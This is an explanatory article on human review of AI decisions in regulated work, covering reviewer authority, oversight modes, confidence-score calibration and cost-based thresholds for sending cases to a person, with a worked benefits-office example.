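# Human review of AI decisions in regulated work: confidence thresholds, mandatory intervention and staged transfer of authority

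## Tasks, authority and responsibility in AI-assisted decisions

In human review of AI decisions, a person checks what an AI system recommends or decides and has the power to change or refuse it. This is common in closely regulated work, where a mistake can harm someone's health or cause them to lose their income or home. For example, a pharmacist checks a prescription that software has flagged, a radiologist reads a scan alongside the software's own reading, and a claims handler signs off an insurance payout. In some cases a person reviews every decision, and in others the system settles the simple cases alone and a person reviews the rest. People call nearly all of these arrangements "human in the loop", a loose phrase that covers both a doctor who makes the diagnosis herself and a clerk who can only press "approve".

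AI-assisted decisions involve four parties. The operator is the organisation that uses the system and sets its review rules, such as a hospital or a benefits office. The provider develops the system or places it on the market. The reviewer is the person who checks a recommendation and can change or refuse it. The regulator is the public authority that enforces the rules on operators and providers. Other documents use "operator" differently. In the EU's AI Act, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the organisation using the system is a "deployer", and "operator" covers the whole supply chain, including importers and distributors. In the European Data Protection Supervisor's paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), "operator" means the individual reviewer.

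### Why operators automate and regulators want a person

In an invented example, a public office decides 10,000 benefit applications a month. At fifteen minutes a file, the work takes 2,500 hours, or about twenty caseworkers with 125 hours each. When applications rise, the queue grows, and many of the people in it are short of money. If a system can settle 7,000 plain cases in seconds, its coverage, the share of cases decided without human review, is 70%. The remaining 3,000 files need 750 hours, which is work for six people. The office can cut fourteen posts, or it can keep all twenty and give each hard file fifty minutes instead of fifteen. Coverage is the same either way, but the human check will be much better if the office keeps all twenty.

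Regulators ask for human oversight because of the risks in the 7,000. The EDPS lists opacity, bias and discrimination among the risks. Under the AI Act, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights" (quoted in Kandikatla and Radeljić, *AI and Human Oversight*, 2025). Public feeling also plays a part. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that people would keep a role in automated plants partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems with no human component.

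None of this shows that the reviewer will catch errors. In a 2022 critique, also quoted by Kandikatla and Radeljić, Green argues that people cannot perform the oversight that policy assigns to them, and that requiring it lends legitimacy to faulty government algorithms. Green would move the main check from individual reviewers to institutions. The EDPS does not go that far, but it also rejects the idea that having a human reviewer excuses a defective system. Review also takes time, and the delay can harm an applicant who needs an emergency payment.

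### One application, from form to audit

A woman who cleans offices applies for housing support and declares an income of 900 euros a month. The input to the system is her form, her payslips and a record that the software fetches from the tax authority, which puts her income at 1,150. The model's output is "refuse", with a confidence score of 0.83. A confidence score is a number the system attaches to an output to express how likely it is to be right. (Whether outputs scored 0.83 really are right 83% of the time is something the office has to measure.)

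The system then applies a routing rule. The office has set its review threshold at 0.90, so any case with a lower score must go to a reviewer. This case falls below the threshold, and the system passes it to a reviewer, a step known as deferral. If the score had been 0.96, the refusal letter would have gone out without anyone reading it, unless a separate rule sent all refusals to a person regardless of score.

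Someone has to build the mechanism that hands a case over to a person. The EDPS says people wrongly take automatic hand-over for granted, and that a system without an escalation mechanism can register high uncertainty and carry on regardless. In one of its examples, a welfare system finds income records that conflict with the declared income. The EDPS wants such a system to alert a person and, where necessary, transfer control. A direct check for that conflict is worth having alongside the confidence threshold, because a model that relies on the tax record may well give its answer a high score.

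The reviewer opens the file, rings the employer and learns that the extra 250 euros was a one-off payment for untaken holiday. She overrules the recommendation and grants the support. Her decision is the final one, and the applicant gets a letter.

The office then needs to record what the system received, what it recommended and with what score, which rule routed the case, who decided, and what that person changed and why. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives a similar list for proving that oversight exists: a named reviewer, the authority to decide, the trigger for stepping in, the escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. It warns that an organisation chart does not prove any of this. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the AI Act requires the automatic logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months,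 and longer where the system's purpose calls for it. If applicants can appeal after eight months, the office should keep its logs for longer than the six-month minimum.

An auditor later draws a batch of files and compares the decisions with the facts. Automatic decisions, unlike those a reviewer handled, have not been checked before, so audits and complaints may be the only ways the office learns of mistakes in them.

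### Who does the work, who decides, who answers

The term "human in the loop" conflates the task (who does the work), authority (who can make or stop the decision) and responsibility (who answers for harm). A person can have any one of these without the other two.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Within one system, each function can be automated to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. In the cleaner's case, the software fetched the tax record and worked out her income by itself, then proposed a decision that a person could overturn, so "the system only advises" was true only of the decision. If the reviewer had seen only the figure of 1,150 and not the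 payslips, she would have accepted most of the machine's work before starting her own. For this reason, the paper proposes choosing the level of automation first by its effect on human performance, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of wrong decisions.

Authority is harder to see, since two offices with the same rulebook can give their reviewers very different powers. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) propose a test from computability theory, the mathematics of what programs can compute. They treat the person as an "oracle", an outside source that a program can consult, and count a query only if the person's answer can change which outcomes remain possible.

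- With no real query, the person can halt the process and do nothing else. The paper's term is trivial monitoring. A driver who may accept or reject a single proposed route is in this position, and so is a reviewer who can only release or block a refusal letter.
- With exactly one, placed at the end, the person's answer becomes the output. This is endpoint action: the driver picks from several routes, or the reviewer chooses between a full grant, a part grant and a refusal.
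- With more than one, the work passes back and forth, and the paper speaks of involved interaction. A reviewer who corrects the income figure, runs the assessment again and then questions the new result is working this way.

"Trivial" is a mathematical label here and does not mean unimportant. Chiodo and colleagues regard the power to stop a process as a crucial safety role. It also requires less of the person, because someone may be able to recognise a bad decision without being able to produce a good one.

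The test also shows that people can lose authority without any change in the formal rules. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, each with its own level of support. Advisers had the formal power to change the category, but the EDPS reports that they had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidance on when to overrule the result, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. Under the formal rules each case contained one real query, but there was none in offices where the manager had forbidden changes.

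People tend to remain responsible for a decision even when they no longer have authority over it. Suppose a reviewer at a benefits office has to clear 150 refusals in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, which allows three minutes for each. Her screen shows the software's recommendation, the score and a one-line reason, but she cannot open the database that holds the payslips. In one of the refusals she signs, the software has counted a holiday payment as regular wages, and a family loses its flat. Her name is on the letter, although the software did the assessment and the manager who set the quota and the designer who left out the payslips determined how much she could find out.

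The researcher M. C. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone", which Chiodo and colleagues take up, for a person who takes the blame for a faulty system while the system stays in service. The name comes from the part of a car that folds in a crash to protect the rest. A fair arrangement would give nobody more responsibility than authority, or more authority than they have the time, information and skill to use.

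Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. According to the EDPS, they had, at least in theory, both the power and the understanding to overrule them, but many passed notices through without proper review because management set volume targets. More training might have helped the Polish advisers, but it would have done little for the Australian staff, who were responding to those targets.

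Giving the reviewer a larger part in a decision makes the process easier to inspect but blame harder to assign. Each real query reveals a little of what the machine is doing at that point, so an involved interaction is easier to inspect than a single verdict from an opaque system. But the final decision then combines human and machine steps, which makes it harder to tell whose step caused any harm. Chiodo and colleagues consider this trade-off unavoidable. The law must still assign liability, and its human oversight duties are one attempt to do so.

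### Three operating modes

In advisory mode, a person sees the system's advice and decides every case. Reviewers at the benefits office still open all 10,000 files, so the savings are small. The protection may also be small because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The EDPS argues that the process is in effect automatic, whatever the organisation calls it, if reviewers accept an output mainly because a machine produced it.

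In split mode, the system decides some cases and a person decides the rest, as with the 7,000 and the 3,000. Kandikatla and Radeljić describe the same pattern in clinical trials, where software could process most reports of non-serious side effects and flag those with coding discrepancies or doubts about how serious the event was. This mode depends on routing cases correctly, because reviewers never see the wrong decisions among the 7,000.

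In monitored mode, the system decides every case, and a person samples the results or watches for trouble. If 300 of the office's 10,000 automatic decisions are wrong and reviewers read 500 files picked at random, their sample should include about 15 of the wrong decisions. That is enough to estimate the error rate roughly, but it leaves the other 285 wrong decisions in place. The EDPS accepts sampling where volume makes full review impractical, but objects that it happens after decisions have taken effect, when they may already have caused harm. It recommends sampling high-risk or low-confidence cases more heavily.

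The common labels for human oversight don't fit these modes well. "Human on the loop" usually means a supervisor who steps in when necessary, but Kandikatla and Radeljić apply it to the side-effect reports, where people decide every flagged case. "Human in command" refers to control over the system's goals and general use, which is compatible with all three modes. The mode also doesn't determine how much authority a reviewer has. In advisory mode, a person who "decides every case" may be free to choose the outcome or may only be able to block the letter. An operator can also run several modes at once, such as advisory mode for refusals and monitored mode for changes of address. Aviation regulators classify AI on a finer scale than these three modes.

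### What automation leaves for people to do

Each step from advisory towards monitored mode both shrinks and changes the reviewer's job. Bainbridge described this change in 1983, using examples from chemical plants and flight decks. Designers automate what they know how to automate, and people are left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody planned as a job. In the benefits office, reviewers are left with 3,000 files that have contradictory documents or involve unusual households.

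It also includes watching the machine. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She also argued that the monitor "has been given an impossible task" on logical grounds, since a person has no clear basis for judging the decisions of a computer that was installed because it decides better than people do.

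Knowledge of a process develops through use and feedback on the results, and it fades without them. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop workers from switching the process to manual control.

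The comparison with office work has limits. A caseworker with a disputed file does not have to steady a reactor within seconds, and Bainbridge herself thought people were impressive problem solvers when they were not rushed. Her argument applies most strongly to monitored mode, and to any office that saves money by cutting staff and leaves three minutes for each file. She expected the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, to require perhaps the most spending on training. The benefits office would have to fund that training from the fourteen salaries it had hoped to save.

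## What a confidence score tells an operator

The benefits office's system proposed refusing the cleaner's claim with a confidence score of 0.83, and a person read her file only because the score was below 0.90. Software can calculate confidence scores in several ways, and some predict mistakes much better than others.

### Where the number comes from

A classifier, a program that sorts cases into fixed categories, computes a raw score for each category and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of the chosen category usually serves as the confidence score. Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, tested a more elaborate score on 2,960 head scans, using software that looks for bleeding in the brain. The score, which runs from 50% to 100%, combines the scan's distance from the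 line between "bleeding" and "no bleeding" with an estimate of the model's internal uncertainty. The researchers chose 60% as a useful threshold and treated every scan below it as suspicious, so that a person would review it.

An operator who has bought a closed product may have no access to any of this. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) ran several of their own models alongside a bleeding detector on 2,919 scans and rated each of the detector's answers by how much the models agreed.

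Language models offer three more candidates. A model computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes, and software can read off these probabilities for an answer. The operator can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. The stated number is the easiest to get, and with some commercial services it has been the only one of the three available from a single answer. But the stated number is also generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model learns from its training text how people express confidence, which is different from how often they are right.

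### Calibration and how to repair it

A score is calibrated when it matches the share of decisions that are right, so about 90% of decisions with a score of 0.9 should be right. To check this, the benefits office needs past cases whose correct answer it has since established. Suppose it has 1,000 of them and groups them by score.

| Score band | Cases | Average score | Right | Share right | Gap |
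|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 1.00 | 700 | 0.97 | 644 | 92% | 0.05 |
| 0.80 to 0.89 | 150 | 0.85 | 120 | 80% | 0.05 |
| 0.70 to 0.79 | 100 | 0.75 | 65 | 65% | 0.10 |
| Below 0.70 | 50 | 0.60 | 32 | 64% | 0.04 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, with each band weighted by its share of the cases:

ECE = 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.0545

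On average, the scores differ from actual accuracy by about five percentage points. The gap matters most in the top band, because those decisions go out without anyone reading them. A manager who took 0.97 literally would expect 210 mistakes among the month's 7,000 automatic decisions, but there would be 560. ECE is an imperfect summary because it changes with the number of bands and doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low. Here, it hides that the lowest band was more accurate than its scores implied.

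The usual repair is temperature scaling. Engineers divide all the classifier's raw scores by one number, the temperature T, before converting them into probabilities. A T above 1 pulls the probabilities away from the extremes. Engineers choose the T whose probabilities best fit the known outcomes in a set of cases the model did not train on.

With only two possible answers, this means dividing the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by T. A score of 0.97 has log-odds of 3.48. Dividing by a T of 1.42 gives 2.45, which converts back to 0.92, the share of correct decisions in the top band. The same T turns 0.85 into 0.77, 0.75 into 0.68 and 0.60 into 0.57. If every case is treated as having its band's average score, ECE falls from about 0.055 to 0.011, although the lowest band now fits worse because the same T applies to every band. The office must also revisit its threshold. If it stays at 0.90, only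 decisions with an old score of about 0.96 or more will pass, and reviewers will get many more files.

### Why calibration is not enough for routing

Suppose a system is right in 95% of cases and gives every case a score of 0.95. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but because every score is the same, no threshold can send only the wrong 5% to a reviewer. With a threshold of 0.94, every case goes through automatically, and with a threshold of 0.96, a person reads them all.

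Routing depends on ranking, so wrong decisions must tend to score lower than right ones. The common measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking. Halving every score of a system that ranked perfectly would leave it badly calibrated, but the office could still find a threshold that worked by looking at outcomes. Temperature scaling cannot fix poor ranking when there are two possible answers, because it doesn't change the order of the cases.

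Some current models give confidence scores that are nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, put each of 41 questions about invented financial documents to models from six companies three times. When the folder held only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence between 90 and 100, averaging 98.5, but 83% were right. Lowering every score to about 83 would make the average match the accuracy but do little to identify the 21 wrong answers. Anthropic's Fable 5 varied its scores more. It was right on 95% of the 97 answers it scored at 90 or above and 65% of the 20 it scored between 80 and 89, so a threshold of 90 would have caught some of the errors.

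### Measurements on language models

The clearest comparison of stated confidence with token probability comes from older models. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Stated confidence was high whether the answer was right or wrong, and its AUROC for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones ranged from about 0.5 to 0.7. Token probability reached 0.7 to 0.87. For Llama 3.1-70b, 96% of answers above the best token-probability threshold were right, compared with 59% of those below it. With stated confidence, the figures were 82% and 58%. The comparison leaves out Claude and Gemini because neither gave access to token probabilities at the time.

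*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests why the two signals differ. It reports that models contain well-calibrated information about their own accuracy, but that the internal pattern behind the stated number is almost unrelated to that information. Steering the stated number towards the internal estimate reduced calibration error, but this requires access to the model's internals.

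Stated confidence has improved in some newer models. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.845 for Claude Sonnet 5 on a hard set of documents where only 49% of the extracted fields were right. But models vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and states 25% confidence would get 0.1875. Five models did worse than this guessing baseline, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 0.103, about level with a human volunteer at 0.105. The worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, was also one of Google's newest in the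 test, so an operator should measure the scores again whenever the provider changes the model.

Agreement among a model's repeated answers is limited evidence that they are correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers, 50 for each question in each run, and found rank correlations between agreement and correctness of only 0.20 to 0.59. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's gpt-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. The model is now old, and the exact figure may not apply to newer ones. The errors arise because a model that has learned a misconception can repeat it in all fifty answers, which is probably true of newer models too.

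Results conflict in document processing. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) reports that token probabilities, stated confidence and repeated answers let nearly every extraction through at practical thresholds. The paper proposes a score that compares two different readings of the same document and adds signals such as image quality and page layout. In the score's top band, 99.1% of extractions were right, nearly 26 percentage points above the average.

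But a system that the government of Bangladesh now uses to read handwritten land registers gets good results from token probabilities alone. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* (Munim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) scores each field by its least probable token, which gave an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.97. Using only the first token lowered the AUROC to between 0.53 and 0.64 on the registers' index pages, close to chance. *The First Token Knows* (2026) had found the first token to be the best signal in five of six comparisons, but it tested short factual questions, where the first word may determine most of the answer. In a plot number, the misread digit can be anywhere. An operator therefore has to test a signal on the kind of output the signal will be used on.

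### Errors that a good average hides

Scores tend to be least reliable on the cases that most need a reviewer. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 models stated an average confidence of 88% but were right 79% of the time. The gap grew as tasks got harder, while on easy tasks the models were underconfident. In one task, the models had to predict a person's age at death and state the probability of being within a given number of years. For the narrowest range, they stated 34% on average but were right less than 10% of the time. If the benefits office tests its system mainly on ordinary files, it will probably overestimate how reliable the scores are for a household with three part-time jobs and a lodger.

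Averages can also hide a high error rate in one group. Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants are employees and 100 are self-employed, and every decision scores 0.90. If the system is right for 92% of the employees and 72% of the self-employed, it is right 90% of the time overall. The ECE is zero, even though 28% of the self-employed get a wrong decision. The Bangladeshi system had a milder version of this problem. Its confidence rule passed 2,702 index pages for a quick check, and only 19 contained an error, but in 5 of the 15 test villages the share of correct pages fell below 99%. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, recommends reporting calibration separately for each type of document and each class of error severity.

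No workable threshold will stop errors that come with high confidence scores. When Sánchez buried the relevant documents among irrelevant ones, the six models gave 167 wrong answers with a confidence score, and 72% of those scores were 80 or higher. Under a revised grading that accepts more answers as correct, the share drops to about half. The exact share is unreliable with only 41 questions, but confident errors remained numerous under every grading Sánchez tried. Asking a second company's model would catch fewer of them than one might hope, because the six models tended to fail on the same questions.

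A fact missing from the input causes a different kind of error. The software computes the score from the file, so two applicants with identical files get identical scores, even if one had a holiday payout and the other a lasting pay rise. *When to Stop Asking* (2026) distinguishes this error from a gap in the model's knowledge. More training could teach the system how the rules treat holiday pay, but not that this cleaner had received some.

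Models seem to be poor at recognising that a file is incomplete. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 and four other models 500 medical exam questions. GPT-5 was well calibrated, with 81% average confidence and 83% accuracy. The researchers then replaced the correct option with "insufficient information". GPT-5 chose it only 19% of the time, and its average confidence fell only to 69%. Because the experiment removed the correct answer rather than any of the patient's details, it tests only indirectly whether models notice missing facts.

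*ClinDet-Bench* (2026) comes closer because it uses clinical cases with some facts missing. Models often reached a verdict too early, and in 102 of the 125 errors the study analysed, they had assumed plausible values for the missing facts. *When to Stop Asking* objects that the benchmark makes cases incomplete by deleting facts, so a model could do well just by responding to how many facts are present. Correct answers may therefore overstate how well models recognise an undecidable case. The office needs a separate check for missing documents, whatever the confidence score.

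### One decision, several facts

A refusal may depend on the applicant's income, rent, household size, savings and date of birth. If the system reads each correctly 98% of the time and the errors are independent, all five are right in 0.98⁵, or about 90%, of files. An office that sees five scores of 0.98 and lets the file through is accepting about a one-in-ten chance that at least one of the five values is wrong.

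The land registers show the same effect with real data. The system read the record number correctly on 95.0% of index pages and the full list of plots on 90.9%, but both on only 86.8%. Munim and colleagues therefore give each page the score of its least certain field. Multiplying the token probabilities worked equally well (AUROC 0.949 against 0.946). Averaging them was a little worse, because one doubtful digit barely lowers the average when many others are certain. With a threshold of 0.99, 53% of pages qualified for the quick check, and the system had read 99.3% of those correctly in every field.

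Lonkar's theoretical framework requires a score calibrated to whether the complete set of critical facts is correct, including how the facts relate to each other. A system may read "1,250.00" perfectly but enter it as money received when it was money spent. In the cleaner's case, every digit of 1,150 was right, but the sum was wrongly treated as her regular monthly income, an error that high scores for the digits would not have revealed.

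### When holding back low scores helps

Sending low-scoring cases to a person improves the remaining automatic decisions only under certain conditions, which Doku (2026) works out in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*. Accuracy at threshold t is the share of correct decisions among cases scoring t or more. Raising the threshold from a to b removes the cases scoring at least a but less than b. Accuracy falls if the removed cases were, on average, more likely to be right than those that remain. Doku calls such a band an inversion zone, and proves that accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if and only if there are no inversion zones. A stricter condition, that any case with a higher score is at least as likely to be right as any case with a lower one, is sufficient but not necessary.

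Doku concedes that the theorem requires little more than that "confidence means what it should". It is useful in practice because an operator can test this condition on past cases before going live. If decisions scoring 0.90 to 0.95 are right 96% of the time and those above 0.95 only 93%, raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 will make the automatic decisions less accurate. One of Doku's datasets, on online advertising, had such an inversion when the confidence score used hand-picked weights, but not when a trained model set the weights.

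In a test on 10,000 hospital stays, the system assigned each patient to one of 12 care pathways, and its accuracy rose with each increase in the confidence threshold. Without a threshold, only 35% of the assignments were right. At a threshold of 0.6, accuracy was 86%, but the system handled only 8% of cases automatically. At 0.95, accuracy was 98.6%, and the system handled less than 1% of cases. A threshold can pick out a weak system's few reliable decisions, but people then have to decide most cases. The scores were reasonably calibrated overall, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.032, but less so for patients with sparse records, for whom the ECE was 0.070.

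Doku mainly distinguishes uncertainty caused by too little data from uncertainty caused by a change in the world. Doku tested this distinction on film ratings, using the number of earlier ratings as the confidence score. For users new to the system, the typical prediction error fell steadily from 1.057 to 1.012 rating points as the lowest-scoring quarter of predictions was removed. Doku then trained the system on early ratings and tested it on later ones, when tastes had changed. Removing the lowest-scoring 10% of predictions reduced the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but removing 25% raised it to 1.035, which was worse than keeping all of them.

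Recalibration did not help. When Doku adjusted the thresholds to each latest batch of 5,000 ratings, the error was slightly larger than with fixed thresholds (1.032 against 1.028), because the drift had disrupted the order of the cases. Other signals did better. With disagreement among five models as the score, the error fell from 1.024 to 1.001, apart from one small reversal. A score based on how recent the ratings were also did better than the simple count, but adding the count to it made the results worse.

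All this evidence on drift comes from a retrospective analysis of one set of film ratings, and a benefits system could behave differently. The same problem could still arise there if, for example, the government changed how holiday pay counts towards income. The system would have handled thousands of employees under the old rule, so a score that reflects past experience would still rank employees' files among the safest. A new temperature could lower all the scores, but it could not pick out the files that contain holiday pay.

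## Setting the threshold for human review

The benefits office sends a file to a reviewer when the score is below 0.90, an arbitrary round number. An operator can choose the threshold more carefully by comparing the cost of a wrong decision with the cost of a review. It can also set a maximum error rate for automatic decisions and use the lowest threshold that meets it. This second method is simpler because it doesn't require an estimate of how often reviewers make mistakes, but an operator using it may overlook those mistakes.

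### The cost rule

Chow described the basic rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition systems that may refuse to classify an input. The rule assigns one loss to errors and another to refusals. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* restates the best strategy as refusing whenever the expected loss from answering is higher than the loss from refusing. In an office, a person handles the cases the machine refuses.

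Let p be the probability that the system is right, L the cost of a wrong decision and C the cost of a review. If the office automates the decision, its expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it sends the case to a perfect reviewer, it pays C and nothing more. Real reviewers also make mistakes, and Lonkar therefore adds their error rate, e, which raises the expected cost of a review to C + eL. Automation is at least as cheap as review when

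(1 − p)L ≤ C + eL

Dividing by L and rearranging gives the threshold:

p ≥ 1 − e − C/L

Suppose a wrong decision costs 1,000 euros, counting the appeal and the harm to the applicant, while a review costs 20 euros and reviewers get 3% of files wrong. The threshold is 1 − 0.03 − 20/1,000 = 0.95. With perfect reviewers it would be 0.98, so fewer cases go to review when reviewers make more mistakes. For a change of address, where an error might cost only 100 euros, the threshold falls to 0.77. If an error costs 20,000 euros, it rises to 0.969, but it cannot exceed 0.97 with these reviewers because above that level the system is more accurate than they are. Lonkar concludes that no single threshold suits every kind of field or decision.

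The formula treats the score as a true probability, so it needs good calibration. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) measured the effect of poor calibration in models that choose among options written in plain text and return a probability for each. In one test, the models had to identify the user's intent in a short Portuguese request. A mistake cost as much as ten reviews, which puts the threshold at 0.90 if reviewers are perfect. Jev, a commercial model with fairly well-calibrated scores, cost the equivalent of 0.248 reviews per request. Laya, an open and overconfident model, cost 0.99, almost as much as having a person review every request. Temperature scaling reduced that to 0.79. When a mistake cost as much as 100 reviews, Laya cost 3.04 before scaling and 1.28 after, so full review would have been cheaper in both cases.

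### The benefits office's calculation

Suppose the office now has a more accurate system and sorts a month's 10,000 applications into four bands by score. The costs and the reviewers' 3% error rate are unchanged.

| Score band | Cases | System error rate | Wrong if automated | Cost per case, automated | Cost per case, reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 6,000 | 0.5% | 30 | 5 | 50 |
| Second | 2,000 | 3% | 60 | 30 | 50 |
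| Third | 1,200 | 10% | 120 | 100 | 50 |
| Lowest | 800 | 30% | 240 | 300 | 50 |

A reviewed case costs 50 euros in every band: 20 for the reviewer's time and 30 for the 3% chance of a 1,000-euro mistake. With no review, the office makes 450 wrong decisions, which cost 450,000 euros. With full review, it makes 300 wrong decisions and pays 200,000 euros for the reviewers' time, for a total cost of 500,000 euros. If the office reviews only the lowest two bands, the system makes 90 mistakes in the upper bands and the reviewers make 60 in the lower ones. That comes to 150 wrong decisions and a total cost of 190,000 euros.

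Checking every file therefore leaves twice as many wrong decisions as checking a fifth of them, because in the highest band the reviewers are six times as likely as the system to be wrong. The value of a review also falls as scores rise. Each review saves 250 euros in the lowest band and 50 in the third, but loses 20 in the second. If illness leaves the office with time for only 1,000 reviews, it should start with the lowest scores. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, found similar diminishing returns in simulations. They suggest first setting the number of cases people can review, then finding the thresholds that make the best use of those reviews.

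All these sums assume that reviewers work out their own answer from the file. If they instead saw the system's recommendation first, and caught only 40% of its errors but never spoiled a correct decision, they would correct 144 of the system's 360 errors in the lowest two bands and approve the other 216. Adding the 90 errors in automatic decisions gives 306 wrong decisions, and the total cost rises to 346,000 euros. The office would still pay 40,000 euros for its reviewers and get less than half the benefit.

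The threshold formula also changes. If reviewers catch a share k of the system's errors, a review saves k(1 − p)L on average and pays for itself when that exceeds C, so the threshold becomes 1 − C/(kL). With k at 40% this is again 0.95, so a manager who recalculated it would see no reason to change anything, although the number of wrong decisions had doubled. With k at 20% the threshold would fall to 0.90, and reviewing the third band would only break even. On cost grounds, therefore, less review is justified when reviewers catch fewer errors. An office that wants fewer wrong decisions has to improve the check itself, and it has to measure the catch rate to know whether that is necessary.

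In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) calculate the most a review can cost and still be worthwhile by dividing the saving in error costs by the number of cases deferred. In the benefits office, independent reviewers prevent 300 wrong decisions across 2,000 reviews, so each review is worth up to 150 euros. If reviewers catch 40% of errors, each review is worth up to 72 euros.

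### Limiting the automatic error rate

Many operators would struggle to put a figure on the harm of a family losing its flat. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) give the example of an autopilot, where the harm from a wrong disengagement is hard to quantify. They instead set a limit on the automatic error rate, which is the share of wrong decisions among cases decided without human review. They then look for the highest coverage, or share of cases decided automatically, that stays within that limit.

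A risk-coverage curve plots one against the other. In the benefits office it has four points:

| Bands automated | Coverage | Automatic error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Highest only | 60% | 0.50% |
| Highest two | 80% | 1.13% |
| Highest three | 92% | 2.28% |
| All four | 100% | 4.50% |

With a limit of 1%, only the highest band qualifies, and the number of reviews doubles from 2,000 to 4,000. Assuming independent reviewers, the office still makes 150 wrong decisions. In the second band the reviewers are wrong 3% of the time, as often as the system, so the extra 40,000 euros of review replaces 60 machine errors with 60 human ones. A limit on automatic errors doesn't cover errors in reviewed files, so an operator that tightens it should check how the total number of errors changes.

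A regulator can understand a limit such as "no more than 1% of automatic decisions may be wrong" without accepting anyone's estimate of L, and an auditor can test it on a sample. Showing that a given threshold meets the limit is harder.

### How much a test sample proves

The office has to estimate its true error rates from validation cases, which are past cases that it kept out of the system's training and for which it has established the right answer. Even if 300 automatic decisions in the sample contain no errors, the true rate may be above zero. The usual remedy is to calculate an upper confidence bound, the highest error rate reasonably compatible with the result.

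If the true error rate is u, the chance of drawing n cases with no errors is (1 − u)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for u gives the 95% upper bound on the error rate, which is close to 3/n. With no errors in 300 cases, the upper bound is about 1%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995 error-free cases by Lonkar's calculation. Only cases the system would decide automatically count toward the sample.

When the sample does contain errors, the upper bound is the error rate at which a sample of that size would have only a 5% chance of containing so few. Suppose the office tests 600 files from its highest band and finds three errors. The observed rate is 0.5%, but the upper bound is about 1.3%, too high for a 1% limit. If the office tests 1,200 files and finds six errors, the observed rate is still 0.5%, but the upper bound falls just below 1%.

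The sample must grow rapidly as the true rate gets closer to the limit. If the limit were 0.6% instead of 1%, the office would need about 17,000 files to prove compliance for the same system. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proves that this relationship also holds for more flexible methods, although they may reduce the number of expert evaluations by a constant factor. It treats sending every case to an expert as the safe fallback. In the benefits office, that fallback would fail a 1% limit because the reviewers are wrong in 3% of files.

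A very cautious threshold can leave an operator with too few automatic decisions to measure their accuracy reliably. The prototype in *RobustDefect-LLM* (Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya, 2026) sorts photographs of steel surfaces into six types of defect, and it classified 268 of 270 test images correctly. It sends an image to a person if its confidence is below 0.90 or if the two most likely answers are less than 0.10 apart. These rules sent 237 of the test images, or 87.78%, to review. All 33 automatic answers were correct, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from 89.43% to 100%, which does not rule out an error rate of 10%.

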